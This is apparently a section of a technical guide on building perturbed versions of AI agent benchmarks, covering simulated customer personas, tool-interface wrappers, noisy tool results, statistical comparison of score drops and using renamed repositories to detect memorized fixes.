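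One retail case shows the kind of failure the search can find. A customer wants a new address and a different laptop on one order, and a different watch on another. With the default simulator, she mentions all of this early and GPT-5.4 makes every change. The TIPER customer deals with one item at a time, but she gives every detail before the agent acts, and she approves its summary. The agent then wrongly decides that it can't change both the address and the laptop, and leaves the laptop unchanged. The customer's manner seems to have prompted the error, but nothing she did made the task impossible.

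The size of the drop depends heavily on which model plays the persona. Xie and colleagues found the telecom persona with GPT-5.4 as the simulator, then had two other models play it, comparing each with the same model playing the default customer. The drop shrank from 25.3 points with GPT-5.4 to 4.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 4.9 with Claude Sonnet 5. On delivery tasks, it shrank from 25.0 to 12.5 and 5.8, respectively. The simulator model is therefore part of the variant, along with the persona's text, and a builder should name it whenever reporting a score.

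TIPER customers are slightly more lifelike than the default ones. Their User-Sim Index was 73.1 in the airline domain and 74.3 in retail, compared with 67.5 and 72.0 for the default and more than 90 for people. But more realistic customers are not necessarily harder for agents. A fixed persona that sends fragmented messages scored higher than TIPER in retail, at 79.6, and GPT-5.4's success rate rose by 4.9 points with it. As with the noise that Wang and colleagues tuned to hurt an agent, agents' scores with TIPER customers don't predict everyday performance, because the search doesn't measure how common such customers are.

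### When the customer causes the failure

A lower score may mean only that the simulated customer withheld or distorted something the agent needed, which can happen even with default simulators. Barres and colleagues had people review 200 conversations from τ²-Bench. In 13% of the airline conversations, 12% of the retail ones and 6% of the telecom ones, the simulator made an error that prevented the agent from completing the task, so at the retail rate even a perfect agent would score only 88%.

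Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the customer's tools. When the agent asks about the phone's status, the simulator can read it from the simulated phone, so it relies less on a long written instruction. A builder can do the same in other domains by putting order numbers and dates in a record that the simulated customer can look up.

Difficult personas can make these errors more common. *τ-Trait* adds skeptical, confused, impatient and incoherent customers to τ-bench. Chopra and colleagues found that an untrained Gemma 4 agent solved 65.0% of retail tasks with the default customer but an average of 18.1% with these four, a drop of 46.9 points. Xie and colleagues audited 872 τ-Trait conversations and found serious customer errors in 28.0%. If the same rate applied to the Gemma runs, and every affected run would otherwise have succeeded, those errors would account for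 28 points, more than half of the drop. This is a rough upper limit.

TIPER's own checks do much better on this point. In a comparison of four domains and two agents, at most 2.5% of failed runs with its simulated customers contained a serious customer error. Two people reviewed 150 GPT-5.4 failures that the automatic check had accepted, and a third settled disagreements. They judged the task intact in 148 and identified a specific mistake by the agent in 143. In telecom, they judged all 30 tasks intact and found a specific agent mistake in 29, so withheld or false information is unlikely to explain the 25-point drop there.

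Retail is less certain, because the review didn't include it and the automatic judges are lenient about omissions. They reject a customer who says something false or contradicts the goal, but they accept one who forgets a request or never mentions it. So they would count the customer who forgets the half zipper as valid, while the database grader fails the agent for ordering the wrong jacket. One TIPER retail persona comes close to this. If the agent asks whether that is everything, she answers only for the current item, but she mentions her other requests if the agent goes through a list of possible changes to the order. Some real customers are like that, but an agent that asks "Is there anything else?" has done what most shops would expect.

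It is safest to list the facts each task needs before writing any personas. For the jacket, these are the order, the colour, the zipper and the new address. When a run fails, the builder can then check each missing fact. If the agent could have looked the fact up, or never asked an obvious question, the failure is the agent's. If the agent asked and the customer refused or gave a false answer, the run is invalid. If the customer never hinted that the fact mattered, the persona needs rewriting. AgentPerturb applies a similar rule to deleted information.

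Another useful check is to run the task without a customer, because if the agent still fails, the persona can't be the main cause. Barres and colleagues did this by giving the agent a written summary of the problem and control of the customer's tools as well as its own. Success was 18 points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini in ordinary conversations than in this version.

Excluding invalid runs can distort the comparison. If a persona tends to make runs on long tasks invalid, the remaining runs are shorter and probably easier, so the measured drop will be too small. A builder should apply the same validity check to the default customer, publish the number of exclusions in each condition, and give the score drop with and without the excluded runs.

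## Changing tool names, schemas and returned data

The agent in τ-bench can read and change orders only through its tools. A builder can therefore change what the tools look like without changing the policy, the records or the customer.

### What the agent is told about a tool

Before the first step, the scaffold gives the agent a definition of each tool. The definition contains the tool's name, a description of what it does, and a schema that lists the parameters, their types and which ones are required. The definition often leaves out the returned fields, so the agent first sees those when a call succeeds.

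A wrapper is a layer of code between the agent and the original tool. It shows the agent a changed definition, translates each call into the original form, runs the original tool, and translates the result for the agent. The original tool stays the same, so the builder can usually keep the database and the grader.

Suppose a shop has a tool `get_order(order_id)`. The variant renames the parameter to `order_ref`, returns the fields in a different order, and writes dates in words. A second tool, `find_orders`, takes a date as input.

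| Message | What the agent writes or reads | What the original tool receives or returns |
|---|---|---|
| Call | `get_order(order_ref="#W1000001")` | `get_order(order_id="#W1000001")` |
| Result | `{"total": 38.00, "delivered_on": "3 April 2026", "status": "delivered"}` | `{"status": "delivered", "delivered_on": "2026-04-03", "total": 38.00}` |
| Later call | `find_orders(delivered_on="3 April 2026")` | `find_orders(delivered_on="2026-04-03")` |

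The last row is easy to forget. An agent that has read a date in the new format will use that format in its next call, so the wrapper has to convert dates in the agent's calls back to the original format, as well as converting the dates it returns.

The wrapper should also reject `order_id` with an ordinary error, because if it accepts both names, an agent that ignores the new definition will still pass. It should translate error messages too, since "order_id not found" would reveal the old name and confuse an agent that had never seen it. A grader that searches the agent's reply for "2026-04-03" will fail an agent that correctly tells the customer "3 April 2026".

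As with other variants, the builder should replay the stored solution, after translating it into the new interface. Converting every date in the database to the new format and back should return the original values.

### New formats on τ-bench and GAIA

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used a wrapper like this to measure what they call environment robustness. They define three levels of change:

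- **Mild** changes only the naming style, so that `flight_number` becomes `flightNumber`.
- **Medium** adds new date, time and number formats, and changes to structure such as placing the whole result inside an outer field.
- **Severe** adds abbreviations, flattened or nested records, and irrelevant text.

Their results use the medium level. On τ-bench, a departure time of "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM", a status of "confirmed" becomes "CONFIRMED", and the parameter `reservation_id` becomes `reservationId`. The wrapper restores the original parameter names before the tool runs.

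One abbreviation at the severe level turns `basic_economy` into `Y`, a code that airlines normally use for ordinary economy. τ-bench's airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows them for economy, so an agent that reads `Y` as ordinary economy would break the policy. The edit preserves meaning only if the variant defines its codes.

The second benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, running code and reading files. It has no order database with a fixed set of fields, so Rabanser and colleagues reformat search results and web pages, and also edit the question. In their example, they remove the capital letter from a question about the population of Paris, add "please" and "thank you", and spell out the date. A lower score on GAIA may therefore come from the altered question or the altered tools, so the two benchmarks' results don't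 measure quite the same thing.

The score is the success rate with the changes divided by the success rate without them, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 76% scores 0.95. One that rises from 60% to 66% scores 1.00, the same as an agent with no change. Because the cap removes gains but not losses, random variation alone pulls the average below 1.

Most models had ratios close to 1. Ratios range from 0.82 to 1.00 for the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, and from 0.91 to 1.00 on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The spread is wider in Princeton's earlier results for 13 agents, *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, where nine agents have a ratio of 1.00 and the lowest ratio is 0.72.

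The ratios for individual models don't follow their general ability. GPT-5.2 solved 60.3% of the unchanged tasks and had a ratio of 0.894 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, while Claude 3 Haiku solved only 20.5% but had a ratio of 0.938 in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a ratio of 1.000, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Claude 3.5 Haiku also reached 1.000 in Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, though its ratio for reworded requests was only 0.737.

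These differences amount to very few tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because the other 24 contained errors, and the published ratios are consistent with a single run of each task with the changed interface. GPT-5.2's ratio of 0.894 corresponds to 14 successes instead of the 15.7 expected from its baseline, and Claude 3 Haiku's 0.938 to 5 instead of 5.3. Even the lowest ratio, 0.72, means a loss of only two or three tasks. The finding that current agents cope well with renamed fields and new formats is believable, but the ranking of models is mostly noise.

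The finding also comes from mild edits. Rabanser and colleagues note that their changes don't yet include migrations to a new schema or interface version, where fields may split, merge or disappear.

### AgentRobustBench's four groups of edits

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger drops. It uses 199 tasks from five tool-use benchmarks: 74 from API-Bank, 51 from ToolEyes, 32 from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, and 21 each from RoTBench and ToolAlpaca. All the tasks are single-turn. The agent reads a request and a list of tools and writes a tool call, and a program compares the call with the stored correct one. The agent has no customer to question, and the program has no database to inspect afterwards, so the scores aren't comparable with success rates on τ-bench.

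The 22 types of edit fall into four groups, named after the parts of a decision problem: what the agent observes, the actions it can choose from, the information about which action is better, and what its action leads to. The drops below are averages over the 21 models tested.

| Part changed | Typical edit | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos in the request, or reworded descriptions of tools and parameters | 2.7 points |
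| Action | A second tool with the same name but missing or wrong details | 15.0 points |
| Reward | A similar tool, with cost or speed given as the reason to choose between the two | 40.8 points |
| Transition | The first call returns an error message | 29.3 points |

With 199 tasks, each model's drop has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the observation edits may have had no effect. These edits keep everything the agent needs, as the format changes on τ-bench do, while the other groups give the agent something extra to work out.

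Reward edits change the request as well as the tools. In one example, the user asks the agent to add a lunch to a calendar, and the edit inserts "Please use a cost-effective option." The agent must then compare the advertised costs of `AddAgenda` and `AddAgenda_1`. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested it was cheap or fast, even when its description gave a higher cost. This is a real weakness, but the original task involved no such choice because it had only one suitable tool.

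Some of these edits are also unfair. The largest drops in the group come from variants that abbreviate the correct tool's name. In the published example, the user asks for a type of gene mutation, and the agent can call `mutation_type.find` or `mut_type.find`. The grader accepts only the abbreviated tool, even though the request doesn't mention cost or speed and an agent that picks the original name has done what the user asked. Before using these variants, a builder should check how many have two reasonable answers.

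ToolEyes tasks don't support the action and reward edits, so those variants come from the other four benchmarks. Their drops are still measured from success on all 199 tasks, including the ToolEyes ones. If the ToolEyes tasks are unusually hard or easy, leaving them out accounts for part of the difference. One model, MUA-RL-32B, scored 1.0 point higher with the action edits. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra tools helped, but the missing tasks could also explain the gain.

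For the transition edits, the agent's first call always returns an error, such as a timeout or a rate-limit error. The grader gives credit only if the agent makes a correct call on the next turn. This works for a timeout, where retrying is sensible, but much less well for an authorization error, where the credentials are invalid or expired and the agent has no new ones. Telling the user about the problem would be reasonable in that case, but it scores zero.

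One of the transition edits, called "schema drift", leaves the schema unchanged. The agent gets a message that the response didn't match the tool's declared format, and it earns full credit by repeating the original call. An agent that adjusts its arguments may fail, although adjusting would be correct if the interface had really changed.

### Training on randomized interfaces

Zhou and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on edited tools. They started from ToolRL, an existing reinforcement-learning recipe, and replaced its 4,000 training examples with 3,984 edited ones. These covered the 16 edit types in the observation, action and reward groups. They left out errors after a call because the training data contain no tool responses.

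| Measure | Trained on unedited examples | Trained on edited examples |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the 199 source tasks | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Drop, observation edits | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Drop, action edits | 14.3 points | 14.7 points |
| Drop, reward edits | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Drop, transition edits | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |

Training on edited interfaces did not reduce performance on the source tasks, but it also did not help with tools that had duplicate names. Success improved most on the reward edits, but the training data included edits of that kind. To test how much of the improvement carries over to new kinds of edits, Zhou and colleagues trained another version on only the observation and action edits. Its success on the reward edits rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. Including reward edits in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%, so roughly a third of the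 gain did not require training on reward edits.

The better handling of errors is more surprising, since the model saw no errors in training. The failures suggest that it improved by becoming more persistent, which this grader rewards. The model trained on unedited examples failed 808 of the 1,194 transition variants, and in 380 of those it gave up without making a second call. After training on edited tools, it failed 702, giving up about 240 times and making a wrong second call slightly more often. Testing whether it had also learned to judge when a retry makes sense would require some errors for which retrying is the wrong response.

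The other tested models, all now old or small, are OpenAI's o4-mini and models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. OpenAI's o4-mini lost 32.6 points on the reward edits and 27.6 on the transition edits.

### Schema drift and noisy results

A wrapper can also corrupt what a tool returns. *ReliabilityBench* injects several faults of this kind, including schema drift, which simulates a mismatch between versions of an interface. It has 20 tasks of its own in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and its 1,280 runs use Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

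The paper's results provide little evidence about the effect of schema drift. At the fault level used in the experiments, 17.5% of tool calls have a fault and 15% of those faults are schema drift, so schema drift affects about 2.6% of calls. A task takes about four calls, so roughly one run in ten would include a changed schema. The paper tests three other faults separately, with success rates of 98.75% for timeouts, 97.5% for partial responses and 93.75% for rate limits, compared with 96.25% for the mixture. On the effect of schema drift, it only remarks that these errors carry over into later tool calls. Each success rate comes from 80 runs, so a difference of 2.5 percentage points is two runs.

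Rare faults can also disappear before the agent sees them. Rabanser and colleagues inject a fault into 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode the wrapper retries up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent. This may be why most models scored near-perfectly on handling faults. A builder should log how many faults reach the agent and report that number instead of the configured rate.

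Wang and colleagues expose agents to much more damage. Besides failing or returning truncated data, their noisy tools return false data, include misleading content, or bury the answer in irrelevant text. They applied this noise to a quarter of the tasks in τ²-Bench and VitaBench, and to questions that require searching for several facts. These are the average success rates over the 25 model settings they report:

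| Benchmark | Unchanged | Noisy tools | Noisy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 63.6% | 41.8% | 56.5% |
| VitaBench | 41.4% | 31.8% | 33.5% |
| Search questions | 36.4% | 29.2% | No user |

On τ²-Bench, noisy tools lowered scores by 21.8 points, three times as much as noisy users did. On VitaBench the two effects were almost equal, so the common claim that agents are more sensitive to their tools than to their users depends heavily on one benchmark. The noise was tuned to hurt o3, yet o3 lost only 13 points on τ²-Bench, less than any other model, so noise that hurts a strong agent evidently hurts weaker ones more.

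These averages combine failures that the agent can see with false data that it may have no reason to doubt, and these are very different problems for someone repairing an agent.

### Documentation that is silently wrong

In the `get_order` example, the agent can read the new parameter name before it makes a call, so a drop in performance would mean that it misread the definition or fell back on a familiar name. If the tool accepts only `order_ref` but the definition still lists `order_id`, an agent that follows the definition will fail on its first call. It can therefore lose points without having misread anything. This variant tests whether the agent can detect the mismatch and recover.

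Wrong data from a successful call is harder to notice than an error message, because the data can look normal. Suppose the refund limit is 30 days, today is 20 April 2026, and the tool returns a delivery date of "04/03/2026". If the month comes first, as the tool's definition says, the kettle arrived on 3 April, 17 days ago, and the agent should give a refund. If the tool has switched to putting the day first, the kettle arrived on 4 March, 47 days ago, and the agent should refuse.

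Such mismatches occur in real software. Zhou and colleagues link each of their edits to a documented failure, and several of these are documentation errors. The documentation for one log-search tool gave "1h ago" as a sample time, but the tool's parser accepted "-1h". A network-inventory tool described a filter misleadingly and returned every record instead of the filtered ones. τ-bench itself has a tool named `search_onestop_flight` whose description mentions direct flights. A builder should compare each tool's description with its code before making variants, because the canonical version may already contain the fault the variant is supposed to add.

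A silent error is a fair test only if the agent can discover it. In the refund example, the agent could learn that the day comes first from another order dated "25/03/2026" or from a tracking tool that writes out the month. Without such evidence, the agent can only guess, and a failure doesn't measure its ability to detect errors. If the evidence reveals a problem but not its solution, the agent should tell the customer or hand over to a person, and the grader has to accept either outcome.

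Grading should also allow for recovery. Wang and colleagues propose a strict measure under which a run succeeds only if the outcome is correct and noise never misled the agent. An agent that believes a false result, notices the contradiction and corrects itself would score zero. This measure may be right where a wrong step does lasting harm, such as refunding the wrong order, but for a lookup that changes nothing, it penalises the skill the variant is meant to test. A more informative grade records whether the agent noticed the fault, how many calls it then needed, and whether it changed any records before noticing.

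The clearest design tests the same change twice, once with an updated definition and once with the old one. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks in the canonical version, 78% with a new interface and correct documentation, and 60% with the new interface and outdated documentation. The new interface lowered success by 2 points, and the missing information lowered it by another 18. AgentPerturb's large loss from false tool descriptions is the second kind of loss. A run with a wrapper that changes nothing, like the fault-free proxy in WAREX, checks whether the wrapper itself lowers success. The version with outdated documentation also needs a higher step limit, for the same reason that StressWeb's random failures do.

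## Calculating and comparing score drops

If one agent's score falls from 80% to 72% and another's falls from 20% to 12%, both have dropped by 8 points, but the first has lost 10% of its successes (8/80) and the second has lost 40% (8/20). Comparing the relative increase in failures reverses this order. The first agent's failures rise from 20% to 28% of tasks, a 40% increase, while the second's rise from 80% to 88%, a 10% increase.

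The drop in percentage points is the best measure of practical damage, since either agent would fail 80 more requests in every 1,000. Relative loss is more useful for comparing agents with very different canonical scores. Publishing both the canonical and perturbed scores lets readers calculate either measure.

There are also two ways to average relative losses. Xu and colleagues report a 26.4% loss for Toolathlon, which is the relative drop in the ten models' average score when the edits are applied. Calculating each model's relative loss first and averaging those losses gives 29.9%, because the weakest models lost the largest shares of their scores. A report should state which method it uses.

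### Floors, ceilings and hidden gains

An agent that solves 4% of the canonical tasks can lose at most 4 points, however badly an edit affects it. Relative loss, which divides the drop by the canonical score, removes this floor effect but magnifies noise when that score is low. An error of 3 points is about 4% of a score of 80 but 15% of a score of 20.

When an agent scores close to 100%, a small drop in points can also hide a large relative increase in failures. If an edit doubles an agent's chance of failing, a score of 80% falls to 60%, but a score of 99% falls only to 98%. For scores this high, the relative change in the failure rate is more informative than the change in points.

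The average can also hide tasks that improve. On one task from the plotting library seaborn, Mahmud and colleagues found that MiniMax's success rate in the OpenCode scaffold rose by 55 percentage points after the code was rewritten. With 20 runs in each condition, that gain is too large to dismiss as noise when considered alone, although a few such results will occur by chance among 432 comparisons. A builder should report how many tasks got worse and how many got better alongside the average.

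### How much of a drop could be chance

Suppose an agent attempts 500 canonical tasks once each and solves about half. The standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 points. If the variants came from a separate set of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, or 3.2 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a drop of 6 points could still be due to chance.

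Matched pairs reduce this error because tasks with the same result in both conditions add nothing to the difference. Suppose 60 of the 500 tasks go from pass to fail and 40 go from fail to pass. The net drop is 20 tasks, or 4 points, and its standard error is about √(60 + 40) / 500, or 2.0 points. This drop is just significant in a paired analysis but would be well within chance variation in an unpaired one.

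Repeated runs reduce the error that comes from the agent's own variability. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variability by running three models in two scaffolds ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, at each of two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word). The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Standard deviations were mostly between 1 and 2 points, even at temperature 0, which in theory removes the randomness.

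If the standard deviation between runs, s, is 1.5 points, the difference between one canonical run and one variant run has a standard error of 2.1 points. Each condition needs roughly 2 × (2.8 × s / d)² runs, where d is the drop to detect. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of finding a real drop at the usual 5% significance level. For s = 1.5, detecting a 2-point drop takes 9 runs per condition and detecting a 1-point drop takes 36, which matches the figures that *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) quotes from the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues. Many drops from meaning-preserving edits are about this size.

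More runs don't add more tasks, however, so the intervals that Mahmud and colleagues report only describe how much results would vary if the same 54 tasks were run again. A claim about other tasks requires a wider interval, which D'Oro and colleagues calculate with a hierarchical bootstrap. Within each app, a program randomly redraws the scenarios, then the configurations of each scenario, then the runs, and recalculates the overall score. It repeats this 1,000 times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. In their simulations, intervals based on redrawing only the runs contained the true score 17% of the time. Redrawing configurations as well raised this to 56%, and redrawing all three levels reached the intended 95%. For perturbed variants, the program should redraw whole source tasks, keeping each one's canonical and variant runs together.

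The textbook interval also fails for single tasks with few runs. After three successes in three runs, it gives 100% with no margin of error. The Wilson interval, which D'Oro and colleagues recommend, runs from 44% to 100%.

### Repeated runs on unchanged OSWorld tasks

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task in a scaffold called Agent S3. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. The agent therefore passed some runs and failed others on about 42% of the tasks, although nothing in those tasks had changed. A builder who ran each of them once before and once after an edit would often see a change that the edit didn't cause.

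They also tested cosmetic changes to the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone. Each model ran each task three times in each condition.

| Model | Average success, original | Average success, changed | All three runs succeed, original | All three runs succeed, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 56.1% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 55.7% |
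| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 51.6% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used two paired tests to compare conditions. McNemar's test counts the tasks that gain or lose a perfect record of three successes. Claude had a net loss of 20 such tasks, which is significant, while GPT-5's net loss of 10 is not. The Wilcoxon test compares the number of successes on each task, so it also reflects a fall from two successes to one. Again, only Claude had a significant loss.

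These figures probably understate the effect, because one of the three "changed" runs is a reused original run. If that run was typical, the average drop on the changed desktops alone is 1.5 times as large, or about 4 points for Claude and 2 for GPT-5. Changing the time zone may also affect more than appearance, since moving a computer from Los Angeles to Tokyo often changes its date, which could matter in a task about "tomorrow".

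Counting a task as solved only if every run succeeds makes score drops look larger. If an agent's chance of success on a task falls from 90% to 80%, its chance of three successes in a row falls from 73% to 51%. This measure suits a user who needs the agent to work every time, but its drops aren't comparable with drops in average success.

Vague instructions had a larger effect than the new desktops. For example, "Make Times New Roman the default font" could refer to the open document or to all future ones, but the grader accepts only the second. Rewriting the instructions to state what the graders check raised GPT-5's average success by 10.5 points. Clarifying the source tasks before perturbing them should make the comparison less noisy.

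### Tasks chosen because an agent solved them

When a builder keeps only tasks that an agent has already solved, as Pu and colleagues did, lucky successes can account for most of the measured drop.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving each of 60 tasks and a 30% chance of solving each of another 40. In one run, it will solve about 54 of the first group and 12 of the second. The builder keeps only those 66, so the agent's score on them is 100%. On a second run, it should solve 54 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.3, or about 52, which is 79%. The 21-point drop comes entirely from lucky successes in the first run. If an edit then lowers the chance of success on every task by 5 points, the score will be 74%, and the builder will report a drop of 26 points instead of 5.

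The remedy is to compute the baseline only from new runs of the canonical tasks, as Mahmud and colleagues did. In these runs, their four models averaged between 76% and 89%, depending on the benchmark and scaffold. Three of the models had no part in the selection, so luck doesn't explain the whole shortfall from 100%. Still, assuming a baseline of 100% would have turned average drops of 1 to 4 points into drops of 12 to 26.

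Rerunning the chosen tasks doesn't make them representative of the whole benchmark. An agent's score can fall further on tasks it can solve than on the full set, so the measured drop applies only to tasks like those.

Selecting the most harmful edit creates the same bias. If twelve edits have no effect and each measured drop has a standard error of 3 points, the largest measured drop will still average about 5 points. The builder should measure the chosen edit again with new runs, as the TIPER study did with its simulated customers.

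### Reported drops side by side

The canonical scores below are success rates, except on APEX-Agents, which gives partial credit.

| Benchmark | Edit | Agents | Canonical score | Drop in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 28 tasks | Mahmud and colleagues' code rewriting | Four models, mini-SWE agent | 89.1 | 1.3 | 1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 28 tasks | The same | Four models, OpenCode | 81.2 | 1.7 | 2% |
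| SWE-Bench Pro, 26 tasks | The same | Four models, mini-SWE agent | 76.4 | 1.9 | 2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 26 tasks | The same | Four models, OpenCode | 79.3 | 3.7 | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Chen and colleagues' four edits together | GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 11.2 | 24% |
| SWE-bench Verified | The same | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 6.0 | 8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | RepoMirage's removal of clues | Eight models | 66.8 | 17.0 | 25% |
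| WebArena | Shuffled element attributes | SCAFFOLD | 42.7 | 2.1 | 5% |
| WebArena, no map site | WAREX network error | GPT-4o | 12.4 | 8.7 | 70% |
| OSWorld | Cosmetic desktop changes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 2.7 | 4% |
| OSWorld | AgentHijack's nine corruptions | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2 | 6.1 | 25% |
| τ²-Bench | AgentNoiseBench's noisy tools | 25 model settings | 63.6 | 21.8 | 34% |
| τ²-Bench | AgentNoiseBench's noisy users | 25 model settings | 63.6 | 7.1 | 11% |
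| τ³-bench telecom | TIPER customer | GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 25.3 | 31% |
| APEX-Agents | AgentPerturb's twelve families | Ten models | 70.3 | 15.3 | 22% |
| Toolathlon | The same | Ten models | 25.0 | 6.6 | 26% |

The most reliable comparisons are between rows with the same source tasks, agents, grader and step limit, such as noisy tools and noisy users on τ²-Bench. The two WebArena rows differ in the agent as well as the edit, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the edit alone. Tasks can also differ within one study. The largest drop Chen and colleagues report, 14.4 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, is on 300 tasks chosen because models showed the strongest signs of having seen them. It therefore isn't comparable with the 11.2 points that GPT-5.4-mini lost on all 500 tasks.

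Xu and colleagues use relative loss to compare APEX-Agents with Toolathlon because the two have different scoring scales. Dividing by the canonical score doesn't fully correct for this difference, because an agent that gets half of a task wrong may lose half the credit on APEX-Agents but loses all the credit on Toolathlon.

Score drops in the table seem to depend heavily on the kind of edit. Rewritten code, shuffled attributes and a different desktop leave the agent with all the information it needs and working tools, and they reduce its successes by at most about 5%. Chen and colleagues' edits are an exception, mostly because of the renaming. Successes fall by 11% to 70% when edits hide information, add false information or make actions fail. Some of the largest drops come from weak models or from edits tuned to cause failures, so the contrast is less clear than it looks. But StressWeb found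 the same pattern using one set of tasks and models throughout.

The evidence about scaffolds is weaker. OpenCode lost more than mini-SWE agent on both coding benchmarks, but only by 0.4 and 1.8 points, which is within the likely error.

Scores alone also leave out much of the extra work that perturbations cause. With Chen and colleagues' four edits, GPT-5.4-mini read 3.6 times as many tokens per task and DeepSeek-v4-Flash read 3.5 times as many. More than 80% of their extra actions involved finding and examining code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

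Dividing the average tokens per task by the success rate gives the tokens used per solved task, which combines the two effects. GPT-5.4-mini needed about 141,000 input tokens per solved task on the original repositories and 658,000 on the altered ones, or 4.7 times as many. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, whose success rate fell by only 8% in relative terms, the figure rose to 3.9 times the original. A tight limit on steps or spending would have turned part of that extra work into failed tasks.

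## Deciding whether a score drop shows memorization

A memorized fix stops working when the builder of a variant renames the function the fix edits. An agent that relies on memorization should therefore score lower on variants, but several other causes can also lower the score.

A score can drop for reasons other than memorization. The edit may make the task harder for any agent, or produce strange text that confuses even a model that has never seen the repository. The variant may be faulty, so correct fixes fail. If the agent has network access, new names can also stop it from finding the published fix through search, which lowers its score even if it never memorized the fix. Dan and colleagues warn of the reverse problem in their locked-down evaluation, which blocks lookups but does not rule out memorization during training.

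Running a known solution exposes most faulty variants, and cutting off network access prevents lookups. Reading a variant doesn't show how much added difficulty or strange text will affect a model, so measuring those two effects requires a comparison.

### Subtracting the drop on new tasks

The model can't have memorized the fixes in a held-out control, so if the same edit lowers its score there too, that drop must have another cause. The builder subtracts it from the drop on the old tasks:

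(old tasks, canonical − perturbed) − (held-out tasks, canonical − perturbed)

Suppose an agent's score falls from 60% to 48% on old tasks and from 50% to 46% on new ones after the tasks are edited. The edit alone seems to account for 4 points of the drop on old tasks, leaving 12 − 4 = 8 points attributable to memorization.

The subtraction assumes that, without memorization, the edit would lower scores on both sets equally. This may be false if the old tasks come from much larger repositories, where renaming affects more files.

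The source of the new tasks also determines what the remaining 8 points mean. A model can know the web framework Django well without having seen a particular fix. If the new tasks are recent Django issues, renaming removes that general familiarity from both sets, so the effect of familiarity cancels out and the remainder reflects memory of particular fixes. If the tasks come from codebases the model has never seen, the remainder also includes familiarity. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) would suit the second design because experts wrote its 100 tasks in unfamiliar codebases and 76 of them are private.

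### How SchrodingerRepo disguises a repository

Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* using the SchrodingerRepo framework. Its four levels of edit are rewording the issue, renaming, reordering definitions and rewriting the code near the bug. A language model rewords the issue by rephrasing it, reordering it and dropping inessential details. A second model restores any missing requirement, and an engineer reviews the result.

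The renaming program collects the repository's own names, including file and module names, but leaves out Python's built-in functions and names from other libraries. It splits each name into words and uses a random seed to choose a fixed replacement for each word. `Query` becomes `Ledger` and `Set` becomes `Suite`, so `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and any other name containing `Query` changes in the same way.

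The files on disk keep their original names. Like the tool wrapper described earlier, a translator between the agent and the repository replaces names in everything the agent reads and converts its commands back. In one Django task, when the agent opens `storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py`, the translator opens `django/db/models/fields/__init__.py`. Because the renaming is reversible, the usual tests can grade the agent's changes in the original repository. The translator in any copy of this design should reject the original names, because a remembered path might otherwise work.

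Reordered code had to pass the same test check as rewritten code. The translator changes only names in the agent's commands, and it records every substitution so that it reverses only those. Reviewers compared 100 random tasks at each level with their originals and found that both versions gave the agent equivalent information. Sending the known fix through the translator would be a useful extra check, since Django builds some method names while it runs and a translator could easily miss one.

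The scores are averages over three versions of each task, each made with a different seed. The table shows the score drops on SWE-bench Verified in percentage points.

| Edit | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Names | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Order | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Local code | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| All four | 8.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

Of the four separate edits, renaming had the largest effect on all three models.

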